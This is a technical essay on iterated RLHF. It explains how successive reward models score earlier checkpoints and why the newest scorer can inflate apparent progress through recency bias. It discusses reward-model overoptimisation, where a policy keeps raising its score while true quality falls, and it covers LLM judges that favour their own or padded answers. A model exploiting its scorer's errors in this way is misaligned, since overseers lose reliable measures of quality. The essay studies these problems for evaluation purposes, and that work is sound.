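# Scoring earlier RLHF checkpoints with the newest reward model, and the recency bias this can cause

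## How iterated RLHF retrains the model and its scorer in turns

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, which is different from helping somebody. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) call this an objective mismatch in *RLHF Deciphered*, and they point out that for many tasks nobody can write down the real objective. For example, there is no formula for a funny reply, but people can say which of two replies they find funnier. RLHF turns many such choices into a numerical score and then trains the model to raise that score.

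Developers rarely stop after one pass. They collect choices, train the model, collect choices on the improved model's answers, and train again. Eventually they want to know how much better, if at all, the later versions are than the earlier ones. The easiest tool to use for this comparison is the scoring model they have just trained. How far they can trust it depends on where its scores come from.

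### From choices to scores

People compare two responses to a prompt, which consists of the user's message and any conversation before it. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that the AI company Anthropic used, in which crowdworkers chatted with a model, saw two possible responses at each turn, and picked the more helpful and honest one. A reward model then learns from these picks. It is usually a language model whose next-word output has been replaced with one that gives a single number. Some papers, including Anthropic's, call it a "preference model".

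The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, links the scores to the choices. If R(A) and R(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

Training adjusts the reward model until this formula gives high probability to the choices people made. Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. Then exp(1 − 2) is about 0.37, and the probability that people pick A is 1/1.37, or about 0.73. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5, and if A leads by two points, it is about 0.88.

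Adding 100 to every score gives A 102 and B 101, but the difference is still 1 and the prediction is still 73%. Since the training objective depends only on such differences, the shifted reward model fits any comparison data exactly as well as the original. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, even with enough comparisons, the estimated reward converges to the real one only up to an additive constant. Statisticians who fit the Bradley-Terry model to a fixed list of items therefore choose a zero by convention. For example, *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) requires the scores to sum to zero. The standard training objective for reward models includes no such rule, so the zero depends on the random starting weights and the course of training.

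Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so a reward model could even add a different constant for each prompt and fit the choices just as well. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe a practical version of this problem in *CharacterFlywheel*, a report on Meta's chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They considered picking hard prompts by their low average scores, but found that the averages often reflected things like length and the number of conversation turns instead of difficulty.

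### Training the policy against the score

In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the language model in training is a policy: a rule for producing responses to prompts. A saved version of it is a checkpoint. During training the policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm (often proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. Without some restraint this can end in repeated text, sudden switches of language or strings of special characters, so developers subtract a penalty from the score:

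total reward = R(response) − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the policy differs from a reference model, typically the model as it stood before this stage of training. To compute it, take the log of the ratio of each response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference, then average over responses from the policy. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they diverge. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use some form of KL penalty. The penalty's strength varies a good deal. Bai and colleagues set β to 0.001 and their KL typically stayed under 100, so the penalty was typically less than 0.1 points, and they suspected it was unnecessary.

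A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves. It does nothing about errors in the reward model, and a policy that trains long enough against an approximate score will find them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied the result, overoptimisation: training goes on raising the reward model's score after true quality has stopped rising. To observe this one needs a measure of true quality, and human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they had in mind. So they simulated the humans. A fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold reward model, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. Other reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels, and policies then trained against these imperfect copies. The gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the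 KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning roughly followed

gold score = d × (a − b log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. A little calculus puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1); beyond that point the policy gets worse by the gold standard while its ordinary score still climbs. A KL penalty brought no measurable improvement in the gold score at a given divergence. It acted much like stopping early, though the team warned that this finding could be sensitive to their settings.

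The gold reward model is convenient, but it is another trained network and is not guaranteed to agree with human judgement. Meta's engineers also diagnosed the phenomenon outside simulations, in the twelfth version of their production chat model.

### One round and the next

The common response to overoptimisation is to retrain the reward model as the policy changes. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, whose own experiments simulate the process, write it out as an algorithm. It starts from π_0, a model that has already learned from example answers. Round k then runs as follows:

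1. The previous policy, π_(k−1), produces two responses to each prompt.
2. People compare the responses and choose. (In the simulation a gold reward model does this.)
3. Developers train a reward model, R_k, on the comparisons, either the new ones alone or the new ones mixed with those of earlier rounds.
4. Developers train a policy against R_k and save the result as π_k.

In round k+1, π_k supplies the responses, and so on.

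R_3 and π_3 share an index because π_3 was trained against R_3. But the newest comparisons used to train R_3 contain responses from π_2, because π_3 did not exist when people made those comparisons. R_4 is the first reward model trained on π_3's responses. So at the end of a project, the newest reward model's most recent training data comes from the second-to-last policy, unless someone collects another batch of comparisons and trains the reward model again.

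In real projects, a single batch can hold responses from more than one generation of the model. Bai and colleagues gave their crowdworkers several snapshots at once, partly to keep the data varied. In the work described in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an earlier family of chat models, annotators chose between responses from two different model variants.

RLHF is repeated in rounds because the policy changes during each one. Responses that were rare under π_(k−1) may be common under π_k, and R_k can score them only by extrapolation. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats overoptimisation as this kind of distribution shift, in which a reward model trained on one model's outputs is used to score another's. Anthropic's team found that their reward models became less reliable at high scores. They attributed this to a shortage of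 high-scoring responses in the data and proposed generating the next batch with the best policy so far. The *Llama 2* report gives much the same reason for collecting fresh comparisons before each new round of tuning, warning that reward model accuracy "can quickly degrade" without them.

Later figures from Meta suggest how quickly a reward model can lose accuracy on new data. Nie and colleagues report that, on their static chat data, a reward model whose data ended in September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5% of comparisons from its last batch and 57.2% of those from the October batch. Guessing would score 50%. The October batch may have differed in its prompts and users as well as in the model that wrote the responses, so changes in the policy may not explain the whole drop.

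### Why the logged rewards do not join up

Each round leaves a record of the average score that R_k gave to π_k, but comparing these averages across rounds does not measure progress, because each reward model has its own arbitrary zero. Suppose the log shows 2.0 for π_1 under R_1 and 0.8 for π_2 under R_2. We cannot tell from this drop whether the model got worse. Adding 5 to every R_2 score would turn the drop into a rise without changing any of R_2's predictions about human choices.

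Logged rewards may include other adjustments too. For *Llama 2*, Meta's engineers whitened the scores (shifted and rescaled them to a standard spread) before subtracting the KL penalty, so a log of the final reward would reflect both steps. Differing zero points are not a problem within one round, because a single reward model does all the scoring.

Bai and colleagues deal with the zero in an appendix, where they remark that the absolute value of a score "has no meaning". Their remedy is mean removal. They put together a held-out set of several thousand samples, ran each reward model over it, and subtracted that model's average:

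adjusted score = R_k(response) − average of R_k over the held-out set

In the invented example, suppose R_1 averages 0.5 on the held-out set and R_2 averages −1.0. The adjusted scores are then 1.5 for π_1 and 1.8 for π_2, so the apparent fall becomes a rise. Gao and colleagues made a similar adjustment, but shifted every reward model so that the initial policy averaged zero.

The adjustment works only if the reference set is the same for every model in the comparison. Anthropic's paper acknowledges that its unrelated plots may have used different sets, so readers should not compare score levels between them. The prompts matter too, because a reward model can add a different constant to its scores for each prompt, and an average over one set of prompts may not cancel the constants in another.

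Subtracting the mean also leaves the scale of the scores unchanged. The Bradley–Terry formula should fix that scale, because a one-point lead corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred, but reward models follow the formula only approximately. Anthropic's models were very well calibrated when trained on helpfulness data alone, but slightly under-confident when harmlessness data was added, with gaps between scores a bit too small. Training can also stretch the scale on purpose, as when Meta added a margin to the training objective for *Llama 2* so that clearly different responses would get scores further apart.

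Suppose R_2's scores in the hypothetical example are spread 1.5 times as widely as R_1's. Then π_2's adjusted score of 1.8 is 1.2 in R_1's units, which is again lower than π_1's 1.5.

One can also correct for scale. Wolf and colleagues normalize each reward function to mean zero and variance one, and prove that this makes two functions identical if they differ only by a constant and a positive multiplier. To measure progress, one would need to take the mean and variance from a common reference set. If each policy's scores were normalized using their own mean and variance, every policy would average zero and no progress would show.

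Shifting and rescaling rewards cannot correct for a difference in judgement between reward models. Suppose longer answers usually won in the comparisons used to train R_1, but by the next round annotators had grown tired of padding and marked it down. The two reward models would then rank some responses in opposite orders, and adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number would not change either ranking. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes the general point that a reward model depends on the distribution of responses it learned from, and that this matters even more when developers repeat the cycle of collection and training. A curve of centred, rescaled rewards from successive rounds would still use a different reward model at each point.

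To compare checkpoints from different rounds, a team can keep the old ones, have all of them answer the same prompts, and score every answer with one reward model. The scores then share a zero point, a scale and a standard of judgement, and any constant attached to a prompt affects all checkpoints equally. The team still has to choose which reward model to use. R_1 was trained only on π_0's responses, so it would have to extrapolate for most of the checkpoints. The newest reward model is already available and has often been trained on the most comparisons. At each iteration of *Llama 2*, Meta's team first compared candidate models by the latest reward models' scores, to save money and time, and later had people evaluate the major versions. Choosing among an iteration's candidates is a narrower task than rating every checkpoint back to π_0, since some of those are several rounds older than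 the newest comparisons.

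## What a progress curve under the newest reward model measures

Rescoring puts all the stored checkpoints through one reward model, and plotting the average scores in checkpoint order gives a progress curve. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose prompts that neither the checkpoints nor the scorer trained on, and fix the sampling settings, such as the maximum length and the temperature (how much randomness goes into the choice of each word).
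2. Have every checkpoint answer every prompt, once or several times, and store the answers.
3. Score all the answers with one reward model.
4. Average the scores for each checkpoint and subtract the first checkpoint's average, so that the curve starts at zero.
5. Work out error bars for the differences between checkpoints.

Wolf and colleagues similarly evaluated the policy on 2,000 unseen instructions after every 300 training steps within each simulated round. A curve can also show win rates. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to write stories and saved their stories for a fixed set of prompts every ten steps. A judge model then compared the stories in pairs, and the team converted the wins and losses into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

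Using the same sampling settings for every checkpoint can favour some of them. Bai and colleagues found that people preferred their RLHF models' responses without top-p sampling, which excludes unlikely words, presumably because the models had trained without it. They then turned it off for all the snapshots they compared, including the initial model. In the work on *Llama 2*, the temperature at which the best of many samples scored highest changed during RLHF, so a temperature that suits π_3 may put π_1 at a disadvantage.

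Fixed prompts have a similar problem in chat, because another model wrote the assistant's side of the earlier conversation and each checkpoint adds only one reply. As Bai and colleagues point out, this differs from live testing, where the models under comparison write every assistant turn.

### Error bars

Since all checkpoints answer the same prompts, the error bars should come from differences taken prompt by prompt. For checkpoints A and B and n prompts:

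d_i = (B's score on prompt i) − (A's score on prompt i)

standard error = (standard deviation of the d_i) / √n

Suppose two checkpoints' scores on the same 1,000 prompts each have a standard deviation of 2, and their correlation is 0.8. Treating the two averages as independent gives a standard error of about 0.09 for their difference, while pairing the scores by prompt gives 0.04.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends using these paired differences, sampling several answers per question, and correcting for questions that come in related groups. It advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

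A progress curve usually compares more than two models. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) provides a statistical model that extends the two-model formulas to this case. The data can also be resampled many times, with the whole curve redrawn each time. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of reward models for robots, does this 20,000 times, using the same resampled training runs and test seeds at every checkpoint so that errors at different checkpoints stay correlated. It had five training runs for each reward. A company that has trained its chat model only once can put error bars on those particular checkpoints, but it cannot tell how much a second run would have differed.

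### What rescoring holds constant

Rescoring keeps the prompts, the scale and the scorer the same, but not the scorer's accuracy, which depends on whose answers it is scoring.

More data will not necessarily solve this. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* starts from the fact that a reward model generally cannot reproduce human judgement everywhere, so training settles on the parameters that work best for the answers in its data. Call the best parameters for π_1's answers θ_1 and the best for π_3's answers θ_3. Then, by definition,

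loss of θ_1 on π_3's answers ≥ loss of θ_3 on π_3's answers

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts people's choices. The same holds with the labels swapped: θ_3 can do no better than θ_1 on π_1's answers, and will generally do worse. Even unlimited comparisons from one policy do not close the gap on the other's answers.

An invented example shows how unequal accuracy can look like progress. Suppose checkpoints π_1 and π_3 each give good answers 60% of the time, and a judge passes or fails each answer. The judge passes 10% of the bad answers from either checkpoint. It passes 90% of π_3's good answers but only 70% of π_1's, whose style was rare in the judge's training data. π_3's pass rate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58%, and π_1's is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 46%. The curve shows a gain of 12 points between two equally good checkpoints. This is recency bias, a scoring error that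 favours later checkpoints over earlier ones of equal quality.

Ordinary error bars don't reveal this. They cover only the noise from the choice of prompts and answers, so adding prompts would make the false 12 points look more certain. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) suggests estimating the judge's error rates from a sample of answers labelled by people, then correcting the pass rate, with intervals that allow for uncertainty in both steps. However, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a correction shared between models can be wrong if the judge's accuracy differs from model to model. A progress curve would therefore need labelled answers from both early and late checkpoints.

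Accuracy does not always vary this much. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small language model on questions with an answer key and checked the reward against the key for all 25,600 answers in a run. The average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the true accuracy for all 100 steps. An error that steady almost cancels when we subtract one checkpoint's score from another's. But 100 steps with an answer key is a much easier case than several rounds of open-ended chat.

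In chat, the newest reward model can even be most accurate on the oldest data. Bai and colleagues' final preference model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of held-out comparisons from the initial model, 70% of those from rejection sampling (generating several answers and showing the one with the best score), and 67% of those from the later RLHF models. Bai and colleagues took this decline as a sign that better answers are harder to tell apart. These figures are only slightly reassuring, because they mostly measure how well the model ranked answers from the same stage of the project, while a progress curve depends on how it ranks answers from different stages.

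### Four choices of scorer

The table below gives invented average scores for three checkpoints under three reward models. Each row has π_1 at zero.

| Scorer | π_1 | π_2 | π_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R_1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| R_2 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| R_3 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

A team that scores its checkpoints with the newest reward model, R_3, reports gains of 0.5 in the second round and 0.9 in the third. If it scores the same checkpoints with the oldest, R_1, it reports a gain of 1.0 and then a loss of 0.4.

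The fall under R_1 has at least two possible explanations. Training may have moved the model away from what the first annotators wanted, or R_1 may be unable to score π_3 accurately because π_3's answers are unlike anything in R_1's training data. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) found that fixed scorers can saturate, so that later responses fall within a narrow range of scores and the scorer no longer separates them well. π_1 was trained against R_1, so R_1 may also overrate π_1 and underrate every later checkpoint.

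Scoring each policy with its own round's reward model gives the diagonal of the table (0, 0.8 and 1.4). This is the curve of logged rewards from the previous section, shifted so that π_1 scores 0 under every reward model. Overoptimisation can inflate every point, because each policy is scored by the reward model it was trained against in its latest round. The points may also still be on different scales.

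A chain adds up the gain that each new scorer shows over the previous checkpoint. R_2 puts π_2 ahead of π_1 by 0.8, and R_3 puts π_3 ahead of π_2 by 1.4 − 0.5 = 0.9. The total is 1.7, more than any single scorer gives. A chain is attractive because it compares only neighbouring checkpoints, which should be the most alike, and needs no common zero. But its links use different standards, so the sum can show progress where there was none. If the team replaced π_3 with an exact copy of π_1, any single scorer would show a total gain of zero, but the chain would show 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

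Bai and colleagues doubt that score gains are additive, even when a single preference model assigns all the scores. If A leads B by 2 points and B leads C by 2, they expect A's real lead over C to be less than 4.

The team's prediction of human preferences depends heavily on which reward model does the scoring. If π_3's lead over π_1 were the same on every prompt, the Bradley–Terry formula would predict that people prefer π_3 65% of the time using R_1's scores, 75% using R_2's and 80% using R_3's, compared with 85% from the chain.

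### Two meanings of "newest"

When a project has just produced π_3, "the newest reward model" could mean R_3, or R_4 if the team has already trained another reward model on comparisons of π_3's answers. In general, if π_K is the last checkpoint on the curve, the newest reward model is either R_K or R_(K+1).

R_3 was not trained on any of π_3's answers, while π_3 was trained for a full round to score higher under R_3. If R_3 overrates confident-sounding answers, π_3 will probably produce more of them than π_2 did. Wolf and colleagues tracked the gap between the reward distributions of each round's reward model and the gold reward model. In every round, the gap shrank as the policy's answers became more like those in the reward model's training data, then grew again as the policy moved further from its starting point. The last step of a curve under R_K is therefore the most likely to be too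 large, and it is often the step the team most wants to know about.

No policy on the curve has trained against R_4, and annotators have had a chance to reject whatever tricks π_3 learned. But the latest comparisons contain many examples of π_3's faults and none of the faults that π_1 had and π_3 has lost, so R_4 could score π_3 too low, or π_1 too high if the team has discarded its old data. If both answers in each new pair come from π_3, those pairs also contain no direct evidence about whether π_3 is better than π_2.

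Suppose R_4 gives the three checkpoints 0, 0.6 and 0.9. The gain from the second checkpoint to the third, which was 0.9 under R_3, is now 0.3. If a report mentions only "our latest reward model", readers can't tell which of these two gains it shows. R_4's advantage also lasts only until the team trains π_4 against it and adds π_4 to the curve, because R_4 then has the same problem that R_3 had.

### The case for using the newest scorer

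The usual argument for the newest reward model is that it was trained on the most data, is the most accurate, reflects the most current standards, and takes few resources to use.

Reward models do get more accurate with more data. Bai and colleagues' fit for helpfulness comparisons implies about one percentage point of extra accuracy for each doubling of the dataset, and accuracy was still rising when Meta's *Llama 2* team had used all its comparisons. But the newest reward model has the most data only if developers keep the old comparisons. In one set-up that Wolf and colleagues tested, each reward model learned from the latest batch alone, so R_4 had no more data than R_1. Even when the pool keeps growing, the number of comparisons that include π_1's answers normally stops growing after round 2, so the extra data may do little to improve the scores in the early part of the curve.

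The claim that the newest reward model is the most accurate usually rests on a fixed set of held-out comparisons. The *Llama 2* report argued that, other things being equal, a better reward model translates directly into a better chat model. But Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, conclude that accuracy on such tests may not match performance in use, and that many reward models struggle with unfamiliar material.

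Raychev and colleagues compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that answer at once. The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed data at every size, but in seven of eight matched settings the judges that answered at once trained the better story-writing policy, as rated by a larger, fixed judge. This evidence is indirect, because the experiment trained policies rather than rescoring old ones, and the two kinds of judge were trained by different methods. Still, it suggests that a judge's accuracy on one set of answers is a poor guide to how well it does on others, and a progress curve needs a reward model that is accurate on every checkpoint's answers.

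The argument from current standards is stronger. If a company has decided that its assistant should stop hedging, a reward model that rewards hedging is out of date. But standards can also change without anyone deciding to change them. Bai and colleagues' pool of crowdworkers changed during the project, and its quality probably improved. Bai and colleagues also suggest that the workers' expectations may have shifted after talking mostly to better models for a while. An early checkpoint could score lower under the newest reward model because of either a deliberate change in standards or an unplanned one.

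Every reward model the team has kept, not only the newest, is cheaper than a panel of human raters. Generating the answers is the slow part, and the team has to do it only once. *CriticHack* rescored 32 stored robot episodes on a second software installation and reproduced the original scores exactly, so old outputs can go through another scorer later without adding noise. Scoring every checkpoint with every reward model would take little more work than scoring them all with the newest one. Li and colleagues already run old and proposed scoring systems on the same stored responses before switching. Their responses come from recent training, so a team interested in long-term progress would have to add some from its early checkpoints.

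### Today's standard or one fixed in advance

Whether the newest reward model is a sensible choice depends on what the team wants to know. A team deciding whether to release π_3 or go back to π_2 needs to know how good each checkpoint is by today's standard, because today's users will read the answers. R_4, or R_3 if R_4 isn't available, is the natural scorer for this, provided that it can judge π_2's answers properly.

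Whether training improved the model by a standard fixed in advance is a separate question. In the earlier example, annotators grew tired of padding. π_1 wrote long answers because R_1 rewarded them, and π_3 writes short ones because R_3 does. R_3 gives π_1 a low score, which may accurately reflect how much people today would like its answers. But that score is much weaker evidence that training got better at giving people what they want, because both policies did what their annotators asked and part of the rise in the curve comes from the change in taste. R_1 could show a decline over the same period even if both reward models were right about their own annotators.

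A team that wants a fixed standard has to choose it before seeing the results. Of the stored reward models, R_1 comes closest to such a standard, but π_1 trained against it. Researchers who run simulations can do better by freezing a separate judge at the start, as Raychev and colleagues did. Their judge agreed with 79% of preference labels based on Reddit votes for stories written by people. They caution that this does not establish its reliability on the stories their policies wrote later. A standard fixed in advance can therefore still be more accurate for some checkpoints than for others.

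## What recency bias is and how it differs from other scoring errors

A scorer that overrates or underrates every checkpoint by the same amount still measures the progress between them accurately. Recency bias arises when the error varies between checkpoints in a way that favours later ones.

To define it exactly, we need a measure of true quality. Choose a group of people whose preferences are to count, and let q(response) be the score that would reproduce their choices through the Bradley–Terry formula. Then, for a scorer R and a checkpoint π_j,

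e_j = average of [R(response) − q(response)] over π_j's responses to the test prompts

R and q must be on a common scale, so that a one-point lead means the same odds of being preferred in both. For an earlier checkpoint π_j and a later one π_k,

measured gain = true gain + (e_k − e_j)

If the two errors are equal, they cancel. If e_k is larger, the later checkpoint scores too high relative to the earlier one, which is recency bias. If e_k is smaller, the later checkpoint scores too low.

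The table below takes R_3's scores from the earlier invented example and adds invented true qualities.

| | π_1 | π_2 | π_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Score from R_3 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Error e_j | 0 | −0.1 | 0.6 |

The last step looks like a gain of 0.9, but the model improved by 0.2. The other 0.7 comes from the error, which rose from −0.1 to 0.6. For a single pair of responses, a lead of 0.9 predicts that people will prefer π_3's response 71% of the time, while the true lead of 0.2 predicts 55%. The measured gain for the first step is slightly too small, so the same scorer can understate the gain in one round and overstate it in the next.

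In *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024) define almost the same quantity for machine translation. They convert an automatic metric's scores into human ratings, using one curve fitted to all the translation systems together, and then subtract each system's actual average rating. They tested XCOMET, the metric that agreed best with human ratings of individual translations in a 2023 comparison. Among 15 Chinese-to-English systems, its converted scores underrated the best system by 0.8 points and overrated the worst by 2.0. This shrank the gap between the two from 4.5 points to 1.7 and moved the worst system from 15th place to 12th.

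Some of this may be ordinary shrinkage. Converting a noisy metric's scores in this way pulls every system's score towards the average, so the error can differ between systems even if the metric isn't biased towards any of them.

### Zero points and scales

A wrong zero point adds the same amount to every e_j, so it leaves the curve unchanged. Human and automated raters often differ in this way. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models rate social media comments for hate speech, and all nine flagged comments more readily than the median human rater. A uniform difference in strictness would not change the gap between two comments' scores.

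A stretched scale is easier to confuse with recency bias. Suppose R multiplies every true quality by 1.5. The three checkpoints then score 0, 0.9 and 1.2, with errors of 0, 0.3 and 0.4. The errors rise each round even though R is not biased toward later checkpoints, so the definition requires a common scale. A stretched scale would exaggerate a decline as much as an improvement, and it would never show a gain between two equally good checkpoints. It also preserves the ratio between steps, so 0.6 and 0.2 become 0.9 and 0.3. No single multiplier could turn them into R_3's steps of 0.5 and 0.9.

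Scoring errors can also compress the scale. Suppose a judge passes 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones, whichever checkpoint wrote them. If half of a checkpoint's answers are good, its pass rate is 50%, which is correct. If 90% are good, its pass rate is 82%, which is 8 points too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* explains that an imperfect judge's error depends on what share of the answers are good. When a model is improving, compression makes its gains look smaller and can hide a recency bias that makes them look larger.

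Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, use a regression to separate these errors. They wanted to measure self-preference, the tendency of a language model acting as a judge to overrate its own answers. In simplified form, their model is

judge's score = zero point + slope × reference score + offset for the judge's own answers

In one illustration of self-bias, a judge multiplies an answer's reference score by a slope of 0.8 and adds an offset of 0.25 if it wrote the answer itself. If the judge and another model both write answers worth 0.5, the judge gives its own answer 0.65 and the other 0.40. In the study, the reference scores came from people, with three for each of 5,364 answers by nine models. After adjusting for these scores, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still overrated their own answers, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own. The same method could be used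 to look for recency bias by replacing the offset for the judge's own answers with a separate offset for each checkpoint.

### Noise, overoptimisation and a taste for length

A scorer that often misranks answers from the same checkpoint may have no recency bias. If its errors on individual answers are random, average zero and have a standard deviation of 2, its average error over 1,000 answers will typically be about 0.06. A scorer could also rank π_3's answers in the correct order but score them all 0.7 points too high. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites earlier studies of language-model judges in which the judges' accuracy on individual verdicts differed from their accuracy in ranking whole systems.

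Noise causes more trouble in win rates, where it can resemble favouritism. Earlier tests for self-preference counted how often a judge chose its own answer when that answer was worse, but a judge that cannot solve the problem may be guessing. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by replacing the judge's answer with another model's equally poor one and subtracting the judge's probability of voting for the replacement. On a reading-comprehension test, Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own inferior answers with an average probability of 33.5%. The subtraction left −7.6 percentage points, so it favoured its own errors slightly less than other models' errors. For Llama 4 Scout, the subtraction reduced 35.3% to 6.5 points, which is still a real preference. Across all the paper's experiments, only about half of the apparent self-preference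 results remained statistically significant.

The same check works for checkpoints. Suppose R_3 scores π_3's answer higher in 30% of the pairs where π_2's is better. To tell whether this is recency bias, we also need to know how often R_3 scores π_2's answer higher when π_3's is better. If that is also 30%, R_3 is inaccurate but doesn't favor either checkpoint.

Overoptimisation happens to a policy, while recency bias is a property of the scores on a curve. Training π_3 against R_3 can cause both, but either can occur without the other. In the example, π_3's true quality is 0.2 higher than π_2's, so quality did not fall over the round as a whole, but the curve overstates the gain by 0.7. If π_3 were overoptimised and the scorer detected the damage, the curve would show π_3 getting worse, with no recency bias.

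A reward model's general bias toward length or formatting becomes recency bias only if the policies' style changes from round to round. Suppose R_3 adds 0.5 points for every 100 words, and people don't value the extra words. If every checkpoint averages 200 words, each gains one point and the curve keeps its shape. If they average 200, 180 and 320 words, the errors relative to π_1 are 0, −0.1 and 0.6, as in the table. R_3 would then have a recency bias even though nothing in it is specific to the latest round.

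Such preferences can be very strong. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini pairs of answers with the same factual content, one of which included authoritative-sounding elaboration. It chose the elaborated answer every time, although it marked down obvious padding. The strongest of the fifteen judges tested showed little or no such preference, so evaluators need to check each scorer for it.

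### Why accuracy on same-round pairs is silent about the offset

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranks correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define accuracy relative to a chosen distribution of pairs. The choice matters for progress curves, which show the between-round offset, the average difference between the scores a reward model gives to outputs from two rounds. If both responses in every test pair come from the same round, the test provides no direct evidence about this offset.

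To see why, take any reward model R and build another:

R*(response) = R(response) + b × (round that produced the response)

Two responses from round 3 both gain 3b, so the difference between them stays the same. R* therefore predicts the same probabilities as R for every same-round pair, and has the same accuracy and training loss. But each step of the progress curve changes by b. With b = 0.5, R_3's curve of 0, 0.5 and 1.4 becomes 0, 1.0 and 2.4. With b = −0.5, it becomes 0, 0 and 0.4. We could not determine which of the three curves is right, even from a test set of a million same-round pairs.

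In the same way, the Bradley–Terry model leaves a constant undetermined for each prompt, which *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) calls a prompt-specific offset. These offsets cancel in a progress curve, but round offsets do not, because each response belongs to only one round.

A reward model sees text with no label for the round, so it can favour π_3's responses only by reacting to something in them. If π_3 writes both long and short answers, the team can use same-round pairs to find out whether R_3 overrates length and to estimate how much this adds to the curve. But if all of π_3's answers open with a summary and none of π_1's do, the team can't use same-round pairs to find out how many points R_3 gives for a summary, or how many points people would give.

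Cross-round pairs, whose two responses come from checkpoints of different rounds, contain direct evidence of recency bias. But accuracy on these pairs is an insensitive measure of it, because accuracy depends only on which response scores higher. Adding 0.7 to all of π_3's scores changes the ranking only in pairs where π_2's response was ahead by less than 0.7. R_3 could therefore rank most cross-round pairs correctly and still greatly exaggerate the score increase from π_2 to π_3.

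Errors between groups can be large enough to reverse a ranking. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) compared search systems and found that language-model judges placed every ranker based on a language model above the "oracle" rankers, which scored highest under human judgements.

### Hard cases

Suppose π_1 answers a question in two plain paragraphs and π_3 gives the same facts under headings. If the people who define q are indifferent between the two styles, but R_3 scores the second 0.7 higher on average, R_3 has recency bias. If they find the headings useful, the answers are not equally good despite having the same content, and R_3 may be right. A single pair would be little evidence either way, because a 0.7-point difference could be random error.

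A scorer should not ignore every change between rounds. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) holds that a valid judge must keep its verdict after an edit that preserves quality and change it after a small edit that alters quality. Judges that scored 0.945 on the first requirement scored only 0.319 on the second. A reward model like that might ignore π_3's headings but also miss the errors that π_3 had learned to avoid. Its curve would be too flat, and the flatness would not show that it scored the checkpoints fairly.

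Changes in the labellers' standards are harder to classify. Suppose a scorer gives the three checkpoints 0, 0.6 and 0.8. Today's labellers would give the same scores, but the labellers from round 1 would give 0, 0.4 and 0.3. By today's standard, the scorer's errors are all zero. By the old one, they are 0, 0.2 and 0.5, which is a clear recency bias. Both calculations are correct, so an evaluation needs to state whose preferences q represents, even when the standards changed for good reasons.

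Labellers can also get better at applying a standard that has not changed. Perhaps everyone always wanted accurate citations, but the first labellers didn't check them and the current ones do. Then q is the same in both rounds, and the first reward model was wrong about π_1's invented references. If the newest reward model gives π_1 a lower score for them, it is correcting an old error, and the resulting steeper curve is more accurate.

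Finally, the newest checkpoint may really be much better. If the true qualities were 0, 0.5 and 1.4, R_3's curve would be exactly right. Real differences in quality can also look like bias in research on self-preference. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap between its ratings of its own selections and its ratings of other models' selections, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best. The study found no significant self-preference after accounting for the quality of the selections and for two judges that gave inflated ratings.

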